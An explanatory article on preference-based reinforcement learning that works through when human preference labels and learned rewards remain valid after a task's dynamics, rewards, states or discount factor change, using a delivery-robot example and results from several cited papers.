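# When preference data from one task is valid in a task with different dynamics

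## Tasks, transition laws and preference labels

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a program to act when nobody can write down exactly what it should achieve. A judge, usually a person, compares two short stretches of behaviour and says which is better. A learning algorithm turns many of these answers into a numerical reward, and a second algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the method to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, from 900 answers given in less than an hour. Companies that build language models tune them in much the same way.

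Preference labels take time and money to collect, so people who have them for one task would like to reuse them in the next. But the same action may have a different result in the next task. Working out how this affects existing labels requires a fairly exact definition of a task and of what a label records.

### The parts of a task

Researchers model a task as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines this process by its states, actions, transition law, reward function, distribution over starting states and discount factor.

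A delivery robot works in a building with four rooms arranged in a square. The mail room is in the south-west corner, with a corridor to its north and a kitchen to its east. The office, in the north-east corner, opens onto both, so the robot can carry a parcel there by either route. The states are the four rooms, and the actions are the four compass moves. The transition law, which many papers call the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In this building, a move through a door succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays where it is. The transition law is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current room and the chosen move, not on how the robot reached that room.

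The robot always starts in the mail room. It receives a reward of −1 for every attempted move, a further −2 for entering the kitchen, where people are cooking, and +10 for entering the office, which ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9, so each step of delay before a reward reduces its weight by a tenth. Kaufmann and colleagues write the reward as a function of state and action alone, but the kitchen penalty depends on where the robot ends up. The example therefore follows *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), in which the reward function also takes the next state as an input.

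A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "north from the mail room, then east from the corridor". A trajectory records one run, such as mail room, north, corridor, east, office. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards. In this run, the first move earns −1 and the second earns −1 + 10 = 9, so the return is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. A run through the kitchen earns −3 and then 9, for a return of 5.1. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy, including the effect of slips. For the corridor policy, it is about 6.7 in the mail room and 8.8 in the corridor.

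A segment is any finite stretch of a trajectory. Christiano and colleagues end a segment with an action, whereas Knox and colleagues include the state that the last action led to. In a building where a robot's wheels can slip, the final state adds information, because a robot that tries to move east from the corridor could end up in the office or stay in the corridor.

### From labels to a policy

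Suppose nobody has written down the reward function, but a judge can recognize good delivery. Training then runs in a loop. The current policy produces trajectories, and software cuts pairs of segments from them and shows each pair to the judge. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, these segments were video clips of one to two seconds. The judge picks the better segment, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair is discarded. Otherwise, the software stores the two segments with a preference label, but no score or reason. The label is (1, 0) if the judge preferred the first segment, (0, 1) if the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

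The next step is to fit a reward to the labels, and for this one needs an assumption about how rewards produce answers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write G(σ) for the partial return of a segment σ, the plain sum of the rewards inside it. The model then gives the probability that the judge prefers the first segment to the second:

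$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{G(\sigma_1)}}{e^{G(\sigma_1)} + e^{G(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,G(\sigma_2) - G(\sigma_1)}}$$

If the first segment is the corridor run and the second is the kitchen run, their partial returns are −1 + 9 = 8 and −3 + 9 = 6. A judge who fits the model would then choose the corridor run with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The returns are undiscounted, which Christiano and colleagues note amounts to treating the judge as indifferent to when things happen within a segment. Knox and colleagues dispute that people compare sums of reward. They propose that people compare regret, which is the expected return lost by a segment's choices relative to optimal choices.

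Fitting runs the formula backwards. The algorithm has the labels and looks for the rewards, usually by adjusting the weights of a neural network that takes in a state and an action and puts out a number. It tries to make the recorded answers as probable as it can, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1) \,\right]$$

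The sum is over all the stored pairs, and the two values of μ are the two numbers in the label. If the network initially gives every transition a reward of zero, it predicts 0.5 for the pair above, and the loss is 0.69 whichever way the judge answered. Once it scores the corridor run two points higher, the loss is 0.13 for a corridor label and 2.13 for a kitchen label. If 88 out of 100 labels are for the corridor, the total loss is lowest when the gap is almost exactly 2. Real judges also make obvious mistakes, however large the gap, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

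An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the fitted reward, the new policy produces new trajectories, and the loop repeats. Kaufmann and colleagues point out the usually unstated assumption that the fitted reward has the same optimal policy as the true one. The fitting step does not test this assumption, because it measures how well the network predicts comparisons, while training the policy requires a reward that is accurate for the behaviour the policy will try.

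Christiano and colleagues encountered the difference when they collected all their labels at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley over and over. Only the policy had changed, not the rules of the game or the judge, and it now reached situations that the early clips did not contain. This is still a problem. The handbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the need for labels on the current model's own output as one of two main challenges with preference data, and the other includes cost.

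### What labels cost

A single preference label can be very cheap. Contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per label, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would take about five hours and cost 36 dollars at the US minimum wage. In simulated robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match training on the true reward, while the Atari experiments used 5,500.

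Harder tasks need far more labels. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) gives a figure of 25,000 labels for teaching a simulated arm to open a drawer with PEBBLE, a standard method at the time. At three to five seconds a label, that is 21 to 35 hours of watching clips. Text takes longer to judge than a two-second clip. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on reward models for language models, reports ten seconds to five minutes per pair, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that commissioning such data today costs about $1.30 per pair.

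Besides reusing preference data, one can save money by asking a model for labels instead of a person. Banerjee and colleagues had one language model write pairs of responses and another label them, at one to two cents a pair. On helpfulness, the synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where they trained on both. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most work in robotics computes the labels from a known reward function because human labels cost too much. That is fine for a benchmark, but anyone who already has the reward function doesn't need preferences. *SPEAR* (2026) makes the same criticism of computed labels. It uses models that read images and text to judge robot behaviour, and acknowledges that these judges can make mistakes and are not free.

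There is still good reason to reuse preference labels that people have already given. In robotics, each new task typically needs a fresh set, according to *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

Hejna and Sadigh made an early attempt to change that, which is now mostly of historical interest. They used meta-learning to find starting weights from which a few steps of fitting on a new task's labels would give a good reward, instead of fitting one reward to all the earlier tasks. This cut the labels needed on the new task by a factor of 20 compared with PEBBLE. Each new task still took between 200 and 2,500 labels in the main simulated experiments, and 36 to 100 in trials with people. The preparation took far more, with 6,000 labels for each of 25 variations on 10 source tasks, or 1.5 million in all. A program computed these labels from the true rewards. A person working at the 2017 pace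 would have needed well over a thousand hours to provide them.

Two of Hejna and Sadigh's observations are relevant to any kind of reuse. In a small study with four users, results began to suffer once a user's answers agreed with the true reward less than about 75% of the time, so reusing a wrong label does harm. They also expected starting from scratch to work better than adapting when the new task is very unlike the old ones.

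### What can differ, and what one might carry over

Two tasks can differ in any part of the Markov decision process. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) goes through the parts using a simulated two-legged runner, which may have more room to move, stronger joints, an extra penalty in its reward, different physics or another starting posture. The delivery robot's tasks can differ in the same parts. The source task is the building where the judge gave the labels, and the target task is the building where someone wants to use them.

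| Part | Source task | Target task |
|---|---|---|
| States | Four rooms | Five rooms, with a lobby between corridor and office |
| Transition law | A move out of the corridor succeeds 9 times in 10 | It succeeds 3 times in 10, because of a thick new carpet |
| Reward | −2 for entering the kitchen | No kitchen penalty |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Starting state | Mail room | Kitchen |

Actions can differ too, but much of the work on reusing preferences holds them fixed. Hejna and Sadigh kept the states, actions and discount factor the same and varied the reward and sometimes the transition law. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) requires only a shared set of actions; the states, transition law, reward and discount factor may all change. When the states differ, those in one task must be matched to those in the other, and *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*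 (2021) does this with a function that maps each target state to a source state.

The carpet changes only the transition law and leaves the reward function as it was. The robot now wastes moves in the corridor, so the expected return of the corridor route from the mail room drops from 6.7 to 3.7, while that of the kitchen route stays at 4.7. The corridor route, which was the best policy in the source task, is now worse than the kitchen route.

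One might try to carry the labels, the learned reward or the trajectories from one building to the other. The judge preferred the corridor run to the kitchen run, so one could give the corresponding pair in the new building the same label, or have a program infer a pseudo-label for a target pair from the labels of similar source pairs. One could instead discard the labels and use the learned reward to train a new policy in the new building. The trajectories record what happens when the robot acts, and one could train a policy on them directly or cut new pairs from them.

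Some of the three can remain valid when others do not. With the carpet down, a reward function that was right in the old building is still right, and a policy trained on it in the new one will learn to go through the kitchen. But in the old trajectories, the robot leaves the corridor at the first attempt nine times in ten, so a policy trained on them alone would keep choosing the corridor.

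## What it means for a preference to remain valid

A judge may give the same answer in a new building, and a learned reward may still lead to good behaviour there. Either can happen without the other, so they need separate definitions.

### Valid labels and valid rewards

Transferring a label to another task requires a corresponding pair of segments there. The transferred label is valid if the judge would give the same answer for that pair. Since real judges sometimes answer at random, "the same answer" means the more probable one. That is, the label is valid if the probability that the judge prefers the first segment is above one half in both tasks, below one half in both, or exactly one half in both.

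A stricter definition could require the two probabilities to be equal. Suppose the new kitchen is quieter, so the penalty for entering it is 1 instead of 2. The gap between the two runs shrinks from 2 to 1, and a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model now picks the corridor run 73% of the time instead of 88%. The old label is still valid, but a reward fitted to a hundred old labels would overstate the penalty for entering the new kitchen.

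Researchers usually report label validity as accuracy, the share of transferred labels that are correct in the target task. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026), for example, a program learned from labelled source tasks to recognise which preference a robot demonstration follows, then labelled demonstrations of the target tasks with 96.4% accuracy.

A transferred reward is valid if every policy that is optimal under it in the target task is also optimal under the true target reward. The word "every" is needed because a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies optimal, so it would pass a definition that required only some of them to be optimal under the true reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) uses a similar condition for a set of transition laws, calling a learned reward "disentangled"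 if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under each law in the set. The paper leaves for future work a version that tolerates small losses.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one. Write r for the true reward, r̂ for the learned one, and π(r̂, P) for the policy that is optimal under r̂ when the transition law is P. Let J(π; r, P) be the expected return of a policy π under the reward r and the law P. The learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of transition laws 𝒫 if

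$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi;\, r, P) \;-\; J\big(\pi(\hat r, P);\, r, P\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{P}$$

The first term is the most that any policy can earn under the true reward, and the second is what the policy trained on the learned reward earns. The difference must be at most ε under every law in the set, not just on average. With ε = 0 the reward is exactly transferable, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider unrealistic with finite data. Their returns include a bonus for acting randomly, which gives each task a single optimal policy. They study rewards inferred from an expert's demonstrations, but the definition does not depend on where the reward came from, so it applies equally to one fitted to preferences.

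A reward is therefore transferable only to some set of laws. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an extreme example with two states, where the true reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and the learned reward is the negative of this. Under one of their laws, the next state doesn't depend on the action. No policy can influence which state comes next, so the reversed reward does no harm and is exactly transferable to that law. Under another law, where actions affect the next state, the policy trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.81, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10.

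The same worst-case loss can serve as a training objective. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) fix a set of transition laws and look for the reward with the smallest worst-case loss over that set.

### Right labels with a bad policy, and wrong labels with a good one

Suppose the judge in the old building saw only corridor runs and always preferred the run with fewer wheel slips. The new building is the same except for a thin carpet, on which moves out of the corridor succeed seven times in ten. The judge would give the same answers there, so every label is still valid. The fitted reward also scores everything in those clips correctly. But no clip showed the kitchen, and the network happens to give entering it the same score as entering the corridor, with no penalty.

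Under this learned reward, the kitchen route in the new building is worth 6.7 and the corridor route 6.2, so the trained robot goes through the kitchen. Under the true reward, the kitchen route is worth only 4.7, so the robot loses about 1.5 per delivery even though all the labels were correct.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted rewards for three simulated robot tasks to 52,326 comparisons, which a program had labelled using the true reward. The fitted rewards predicted held-out labels very well, but the policies trained on them mostly failed, even though the tasks had not changed.

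| Task | Held-out labels predicted correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the labelled runs approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the distance. The two measures agree in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling behind the head, so the robot got more reward for moving the spoon there than for feeding the person. Tien and colleagues also ruled out the training algorithm as the cause, because in all three tasks the bad policy scored higher under the learned reward than the good policy did.

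Similarly, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that reward models were poor guides for training a language model when they ranked responses from an existing dataset well but ranked that model's own responses badly.

For the opposite case, suppose the kitchen is busier in the source building, so entering it lowers the return by 5 there and by 2 in the target building. The buildings are otherwise identical. The judge in the source building compared three runs. The corridor run has a partial return of 8 and the kitchen run 3. In the third run, the robot goes to the corridor and back twice before delivering the parcel, for a partial return of 4. The judge ranked the corridor run above the third run, and the kitchen run last. In the target building, the kitchen run has a partial return of 6, so the judge would rank it above the third run. One of the three pairwise labels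 is now wrong, but a robot trained on the source reward still takes the corridor route, which is still the best.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, label accuracy was a poor predictor of the robot's success rate. They transferred labels from a button-pressing task to several other tasks and compared training on those labels with training on correct ones. For closing a door, 78.0% of the transferred labels were right, and the robot succeeded 78.4% of the time, compared with 94.8% with correct labels. For sweeping an object into a hole, only 69.5% of the transferred labels were right, but the robot succeeded 80.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% with correct labels. The door results varied a lot between runs, so I would not rely much on the exact gap.

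A likely reason is that mistakes about bad behaviour often don't matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that the usual accuracy measure counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful. In their simplified model of how language models learn from a reward, an error is usually harmless if the policy hardly ever produces the wrongly scored output, or if that output still scores below the starting policy's average, because training moves away from it anyway. Scoring a mediocre output too low can even help, by stopping the policy from settling on it. When they weighted ranking errors by harmfulness, the resulting measures usually tracked the trained model's quality better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still only weakly.

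### Testing whether the data suffices

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether some data is good enough for some use. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and g(R) the result of using R, for instance the optimal policy in a given building. The data suffices for the use if, for any two candidate rewards,

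$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

With enough data, a learning algorithm will find a reward that fits it, but the algorithm can't distinguish the true reward from the others that fit. If all these rewards give the same result, it doesn't matter which one the algorithm finds.

Suppose three candidate rewards for the delivery robot differ only in what the robot gets for entering the kitchen, which is −2, −5 or +1. The data is a single comparison between the corridor run and the kitchen run, by a judge who never makes mistakes. We could use it to find the best route on the old bare floor, or to find the best route once the thick carpet is down.

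| Reward for entering the kitchen | Run the judge prefers | Best route, bare floor | Best route, thick carpet |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Corridor | Corridor (6.7 against 4.7) | Kitchen (4.7 against 3.7) |
| −5 | Corridor | Corridor (6.7 against 1.8) | Corridor (3.7 against 1.8) |
| +1 | Kitchen | Kitchen (7.7 against 6.7) | Kitchen (7.7 against 3.7) |

Only the first two candidates produce the same data. They lead to the same route on the bare floor but to different routes with the carpet, so the comparison is enough to determine the route only on the bare floor. The judge's answer is equally valid in both buildings, but choosing a route with the carpet requires knowing how bad the kitchen is, and one answer, even from an infallible judge, shows only that the kitchen is worse than the corridor.

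Adding candidates can only make the test harder to pass, and real learning algorithms choose among infinitely many. Skalse and colleagues therefore prove in general which differences between rewards each kind of comparison leaves undetected. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same pattern as in the table for rewards inferred from an agent's behaviour: the remaining ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the reward was learned, but is not guaranteed to be harmless in new ones.

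Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the test is all-or-nothing. Two rewards may lead to different policies yet differ so little that either policy would be good enough. They propose computing each policy's loss under every reward that fits the data and choosing the policy whose largest loss is smallest. For planning under a new transition law, their loss is the shortfall in expected return that ε limits, but without the bonus for randomness.

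On the thick carpet, the corridor route loses 1.0 if the true kitchen reward is −2, and nothing if it is −5. The kitchen route loses nothing in the first case and 1.9 in the second. If the robot must pick one route, the corridor is the safer choice. If it can choose at random, taking the corridor about two times in three limits the expected loss to about 0.7 in either case. So the comparison fails the test of Skalse and colleagues but still guarantees a limit on the expected loss, though whether 0.7 is acceptable depends on the application.

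### The argument for transfer

The argument for reusing preference data in a new task has five premises. The first four are meant to show that the transferred labels are valid, and the fifth is meant to show that a reward fitted to those labels will produce a good policy.

1. The judge applies the same standard in both tasks. A label records what a particular judge thought, and without this premise even an identical pair of segments could get a different answer. Wang and colleagues assume a weaker version, in which preferences share some structure across related tasks. People watching robot arms, for example, may consistently like efficient approaches and stable handling of objects, whatever the arm is supposed to do. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* relies on a list of possible preferences fixed in advance.

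2. States and actions correspond. This premise determines which target pair a source label belongs to. If both buildings have the same four rooms, the matching is obvious. If the new one has a lobby between the corridor and the office, someone has to decide whether the lobby counts as part of the corridor, or as something the judge has never seen.

3. Rewards agree on corresponding transitions. This makes the corresponding segments worth the same. It is separate from the first premise, because a judge who dislikes disturbing people can keep that standard in a building where the kitchen is empty, and entering it then costs nothing. Villin and colleagues build the premise into their problem by letting tasks differ only in their dynamics. It has to concern transitions because the average reward of an action depends on the transition law. An attempt to enter the kitchen earns −2.8 on average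 if it succeeds nine times in ten, but −1.6 if it succeeds three times in ten.

4. The label does not depend on the transition law, or the laws agree. A judge who adds up the rewards in a segment needs to know only what happened in it, but one who compares regret, as Knox and colleagues propose, must also take the transition law into account. Going north from the mail room is the right choice on the bare floor and a mistake on the thick carpet. The premise excludes such changes of mind, either because the judge ignores the law or because the law stays the same.

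5. The data covers what the target needs. The labelled segments must contain the transitions that decide the best policy in the target task, which the clips without a kitchen did not. The answers must also settle the rewards of those transitions precisely enough, which the single comparison did not do for the carpeted building. If the two tasks have very different reachable states, Skalse and colleagues note, no guarantee is possible, and the learned reward in the new states depends mostly on how the learning algorithm happens to fill the gaps.

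## Why a shared action space is not enough

PEARL, the method of Liu and colleagues, transfers labels between tasks that need to share only their actions. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, also describes PEARL as applying "when tasks share an action space". A shared action space supplies at most half of one of the five premises above, that states and actions correspond, so it does not ensure that the transferred labels are correct.

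### Running and being right

A method can run only if the data meets its input requirements, but its output is correct only if its validity conditions also hold in the tasks. For example, a program that subtracts one list of numbers from another requires lists of equal length, but it still returns a meaningless answer if one list contains temperatures and the other prices.

Liu and colleagues tested PEARL against a simpler method that measures how similar a source trajectory is to a target trajectory. The simpler method could not transfer labels from fitting a nut over a rod to lifting a cube, because the two tasks describe a state with lists of different lengths. PEARL could, because it measures distances only between trajectories of the same task and then matches the two sets of distances. Wang and colleagues describe PEARL as needing states and actions of equal length, but this transfer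 shows that it does not need states of equal length.

The same calculation would work on actions of different lengths, so the matching step doesn't strictly need a shared action space either. Liu and colleagues still list their reliance on one as a limitation. This makes more sense as a concern about validity, because similar patterns of distances are weaker evidence that the trajectories correspond when the two tasks have different actions.

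Wang and colleagues tried PEARL on pairs of tasks with different robots, padding the shorter lists with zeros until the lengths matched. This padding doesn't change the Euclidean distance between two trajectories, so it gives no information about which joint of one robot corresponds to which joint of the other. PEARL still ran, but its labels became much less accurate.

People who train one model on data from many robots face the same problem. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) collected 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot. To train their models, they converted each action to seven numbers for the position, orientation and opening of the robot's gripper. These numbers are positions in some datasets and velocities in others, and the coordinate axes don't always agree. O'Neill and colleagues note that the same seven numbers can therefore produce very different motions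 on different robots. Training on the combined data still improved the resulting policies, perhaps because the model also received camera images, which show what kind of robot it is controlling. An action sequence with only a preference label lacks that context. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls for trajectories from different robots to have compatible physical meaning, not just the same array shape, before they are combined.

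### Four counterexamples

In each of the following examples, the source and target tasks have the same two actions, but another part of the task changes.

A preference between actions can become wrong when the transition law changes, even if the action space stays the same. For example, a robot stands in the middle of a corridor, with a charger at the right-hand end and nothing at the left. Its actions are "left" and "right", and it earns 1 for reaching the charger and 0 otherwise. The judge prefers the clip in which it goes right. In the target task, the motors are connected the wrong way round, so "right" moves the robot left. The judge still wants the robot at the charger, and the reward still depends only on where it ends up. The label is now wrong if we transfer it as "the action right is better than the action left", but still valid if we transfer it as "ending at the charger is better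 than ending at the other end".

Two tasks can share an action space but have different rewards. Suppose a robot arm can push or pull a drawer, and the source task is to open the drawer while the target task is to close it. The arm, the drawer and the physics are identical. If the reward for opening is the distance the drawer moves outwards, and the reward for closing is the negative of that, every partial return changes sign between the tasks. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference probability of P then becomes 1 − P, so a judge who chooses a pulling clip 88% of the time in the source task chooses it 12% of the time in the target task.

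Every label except a tie therefore reverses. This is worse than random labels, because the arm would learn to open a drawer it should close instead of learning nothing. Someone who knew about the reversal could flip the labels without losing any information. But the actions are push and pull in both tasks, so no one could tell from the actions alone that the labels need flipping.

Opening and closing a drawer are both tasks in *Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark of 50 tabletop tasks for a simulated arm, which Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use. Preferences between clips reverse only partly from one of these tasks to the other. According to *QMP* (2023), a paper on sharing behaviour between tasks, the default rewards combine the distance from the hand to the object with the distance from the object to its goal. As long as the drawer stays still, a clip of the arm reaching for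 the handle should therefore rank above a clip of it waving in the air in both tasks.

The discount factor can also change which action is better. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 immediately, while the other earns a reward of 3, but only two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delayed reward is worth 0.9² × 3 = 2.43, so waiting is better. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, so the immediate reward is better. The two actions are equally good at a discount factor of about 0.58.

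Whether the label reverses depends on whether the judge discounts rewards. A judge who discounts as the task does, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model, prefers waiting 81% of the time in the source task and 44% of the time in the target task, so the old label is no longer valid. But in the standard model, which Liu and colleagues also use, the judge adds up the rewards without discounting them. This judge compares 3 with 1 in both tasks and gives the same answer, provided the clips are long enough to show the delayed reward. The label is then still valid, although the preferred segment no longer shows the better choice for the target task. A reward fitted to such labels can still lead to the right policy, because the training algorithm applies the new discount factor.

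Finally, the states can change. Suppose a motor can turn clockwise or counterclockwise. In the source task it moves a window blind, and the judge prefers the clockwise clip because the blind goes up. In the target task the same motor works a valve that fills or drains a water tank. The transition law and reward also change, since both are functions of the state. But even before considering those changes, the transferred label is neither right nor wrong until someone decides whether a raised blind corresponds to a full tank or an empty one. The two choices give opposite labels, and the shared action "clockwise" doesn't help to decide between them.

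This problem is easy to miss when the states have the same format. *Meta-World+* (2025), a revision of the benchmark, describes a 39-number observation format that all 50 tasks share. Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, note that some of these numbers mean different things in different tasks. The numbers for an object's position might describe a drawer in one task and a ball in another. In tasks with only one object, the numbers for a second object are all zero.

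### What a label compares

The rewired corridor keeps the action name "right" but changes what the action does. *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and *Learning Action-Transferable Policy with Action Embedding* (2019) both characterise actions by how they change the state. The second paper trains a network to predict the next state and gives similar numerical codes to actions with similar effects. By this standard, "right" in the source corridor is the same action as "left" in the target corridor. The transition law determines what an action does, and it may change in PEARL's setting.

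Anyone who transfers a label therefore has to specify what it compares. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth et al., 2017) distinguishes preferences between actions in a given state, between states, and between trajectories. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same classification. The corridor example shows why the choice matters.

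| What the label compares | Corresponding pair after the rewiring | Transferred label |
|---|---|---|
| Actions: "right" is better than "left" | "Right" now leads away from the charger | Wrong |
| States: the charger is better than the other end | The same two places | Valid |
| Whole transitions: middle, "right", charger is better than middle, "left", other end | None, because neither transition can happen | Undefined |

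Preferences between states are harder to act on than preferences between actions. A robot can follow a preference between actions immediately, although Wirth and colleagues warn that a preference based on immediate reward holds only for the state in which the judge gave it. To turn preferences between states into a policy, they explain, the robot needs the transition law. If it knows only that the judge prefers it to be at the charger, it still doesn't know how to get there. Preferences between states are often worth using for transfer anyway, because the robot can learn the target task's transition law by trying its actions, without asking the judge anything.

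Most labels in preference-based reinforcement learning compare segments, which contain both states and actions. Liu and colleagues, like Christiano and colleagues, end each segment with an action, so the one-step segments from the corridor are "middle, right" and "middle, left". The same two segments occur in the target task, but there the pair should get the opposite label. If each segment also included the next state, the mismatch would be obvious, because "middle, right, charger" never occurs in the target task. In a longer segment, each action's result appears at the next step, so only the last action's result is missing.

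### The same robot, similar physics and similar goals

A fair objection is that nobody rewires a robot between tasks. Tasks that share actions usually also share a robot and have similar physics and goals. In the Meta-World experiments of Liu and colleagues, for example, the same simulated arm works at a table in every task, and it usually has to reach for something and then move it. These similarities support three of the five premises to some extent.

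A shared robot helps most with premise 2, that states and actions correspond. If the arm is the same, its hand position and gripper opening mean the same thing in both tasks, but the objects still need to be matched.

A shared action space is weak evidence that two tasks use the same robot. Joshi and colleagues rebuilt Meta-World with a Franka Panda arm instead of a Sawyer, and an action still consists of a displacement of the hand and one number for the gripper. The meaning of the gripper number is also unclear. *Meta-World* defines it as the torque that the fingers apply, while *Meta-World+* defines it as the position of the fingers. This may only be loose wording, but commanding a force is different from commanding a position, and a robot could crush a soft object under one definition and hold it safely under the other.

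Similar physics helps satisfy premise 4, which says that either the label doesn't depend on the transition law or the two tasks' laws agree. An arm moving through empty air will behave much the same in both tasks, but the similarity may end once it touches something, since a drawer slides on rails and a ball rolls away. Even a simulated copy of a real robot can behave differently from the original. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, reports that accurate modelling can often reduce differences in a robot's shape and controls, but differences in friction, contact and motor delay are harder to remove.

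Similar goals make it more likely that rewards agree on corresponding transitions (premise 3), but "similar" is too vague. Opening and closing a drawer both involve moving the hand to the same handle, but they reward moving the drawer in opposite directions. *QMP* describes a standard set of ten Meta-World tasks as a mix of shared and conflicting behaviours, because each task has its own object but the states overlap. Labels about reaching for an object would probably transfer better between such tasks than labels about what to do with it.

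A shared action space does not support the premise that the judge applies the same standard in both tasks (premise 1). A judge may accept a hard push on a button but not on a glass door, even if the robot is the same. A shared action space also does not ensure that the data covers what the target task needs (premise 5). If the arm has only pressed buttons, the data has no clips of a door slamming, and so no labels that indicate how bad that would be.

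Liu and colleagues find that PEARL's labels tend to be more accurate when the tasks are more alike, and that PEARL performs less well when the tasks differ greatly. The action space was the same in all the pairs they compared, so it cannot explain why some worked better than others.

### Transfer between different action spaces

Identical action spaces aren't necessary either, if there is a suitable correspondence between the actions. In the rewired corridor, swapping "left" and "right" is enough. *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation* (2024) describes a similar repair for data from real robots, whose action axes did not all point the same way. Ideally, the researchers would have expressed every motion relative to the camera, but most large datasets lacked the necessary information about the camera's position. Instead, they aligned the datasets by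 swapping the axes in each one.

A program can also learn the correspondence between actions. *Learning Action Translator for Meta Reinforcement Learning on Sparse-Reward Tasks* (2022) considers tasks with the same states, actions and reward but different transition laws. For each action in the source task, the translator selects an action in the target task that should lead to a similar next state. This works when the reward depends only on the states before and after the action. If the reward also depends on the action itself, for example through an energy penalty, the translator must match the reward too, which requires an additional model that predicts rewards.

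The two tasks don't need the same number of actions. Suppose we replace the delivery robot from the four-room building with one that has three commands, "forward", "turn left" and "turn right", and starts in the mail room facing east. The old robot's move "north" now corresponds to "turn left, forward". Each command, including a turn, reduces the return by 1. The corridor route takes four commands and has a partial return of 6, compared with 8 for the old robot. The kitchen route takes three and has a partial return of 5, compared with 6. The judge still prefers the corridor run, so the label is valid, but the gap has halved. If the penalty for entering the kitchen were less than 1, the extra turn would make the corridor run worse and the label would reverse. The correspondence must therefore preserve the order of the partial returns as well as the places the robot visits.

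Wang and colleagues allow states and actions to differ between tasks. A small network for each task converts its states and actions into a common form before the program compares trajectories. This made transfer between different robot arms possible, with some loss of performance.

The correspondence may also cover only part of an action. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), which trains one model to control several kinds of robot, warns that padding every action to the same length can line up numbers with different physical meanings. Its model shares the gripper numbers between robots, because opening and closing mean much the same on all of them, but keeps the arm numbers separate when the arms have different joints.

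## Labels that judge outcomes and labels that judge decisions

Whether a label stays valid when the transition law changes depends on what the judge was comparing. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and another shows a car escaping the same wall with a scrape. The first car hasn't lost anything yet, so a judge who adds up the rewards in each clip prefers the first. A judge who considers what happens next prefers the second, because the first car is about to crash. But if the cars in the target task have much better brakes, the first car may be safe, and the second judge's answer could change.

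### Two models of the judge

The Bradley–Terry formula used so far is the partial-return model, which describes the judge who adds up rewards. This judge prefers the first segment with probability logistic(G(σ₁) − G(σ₂)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

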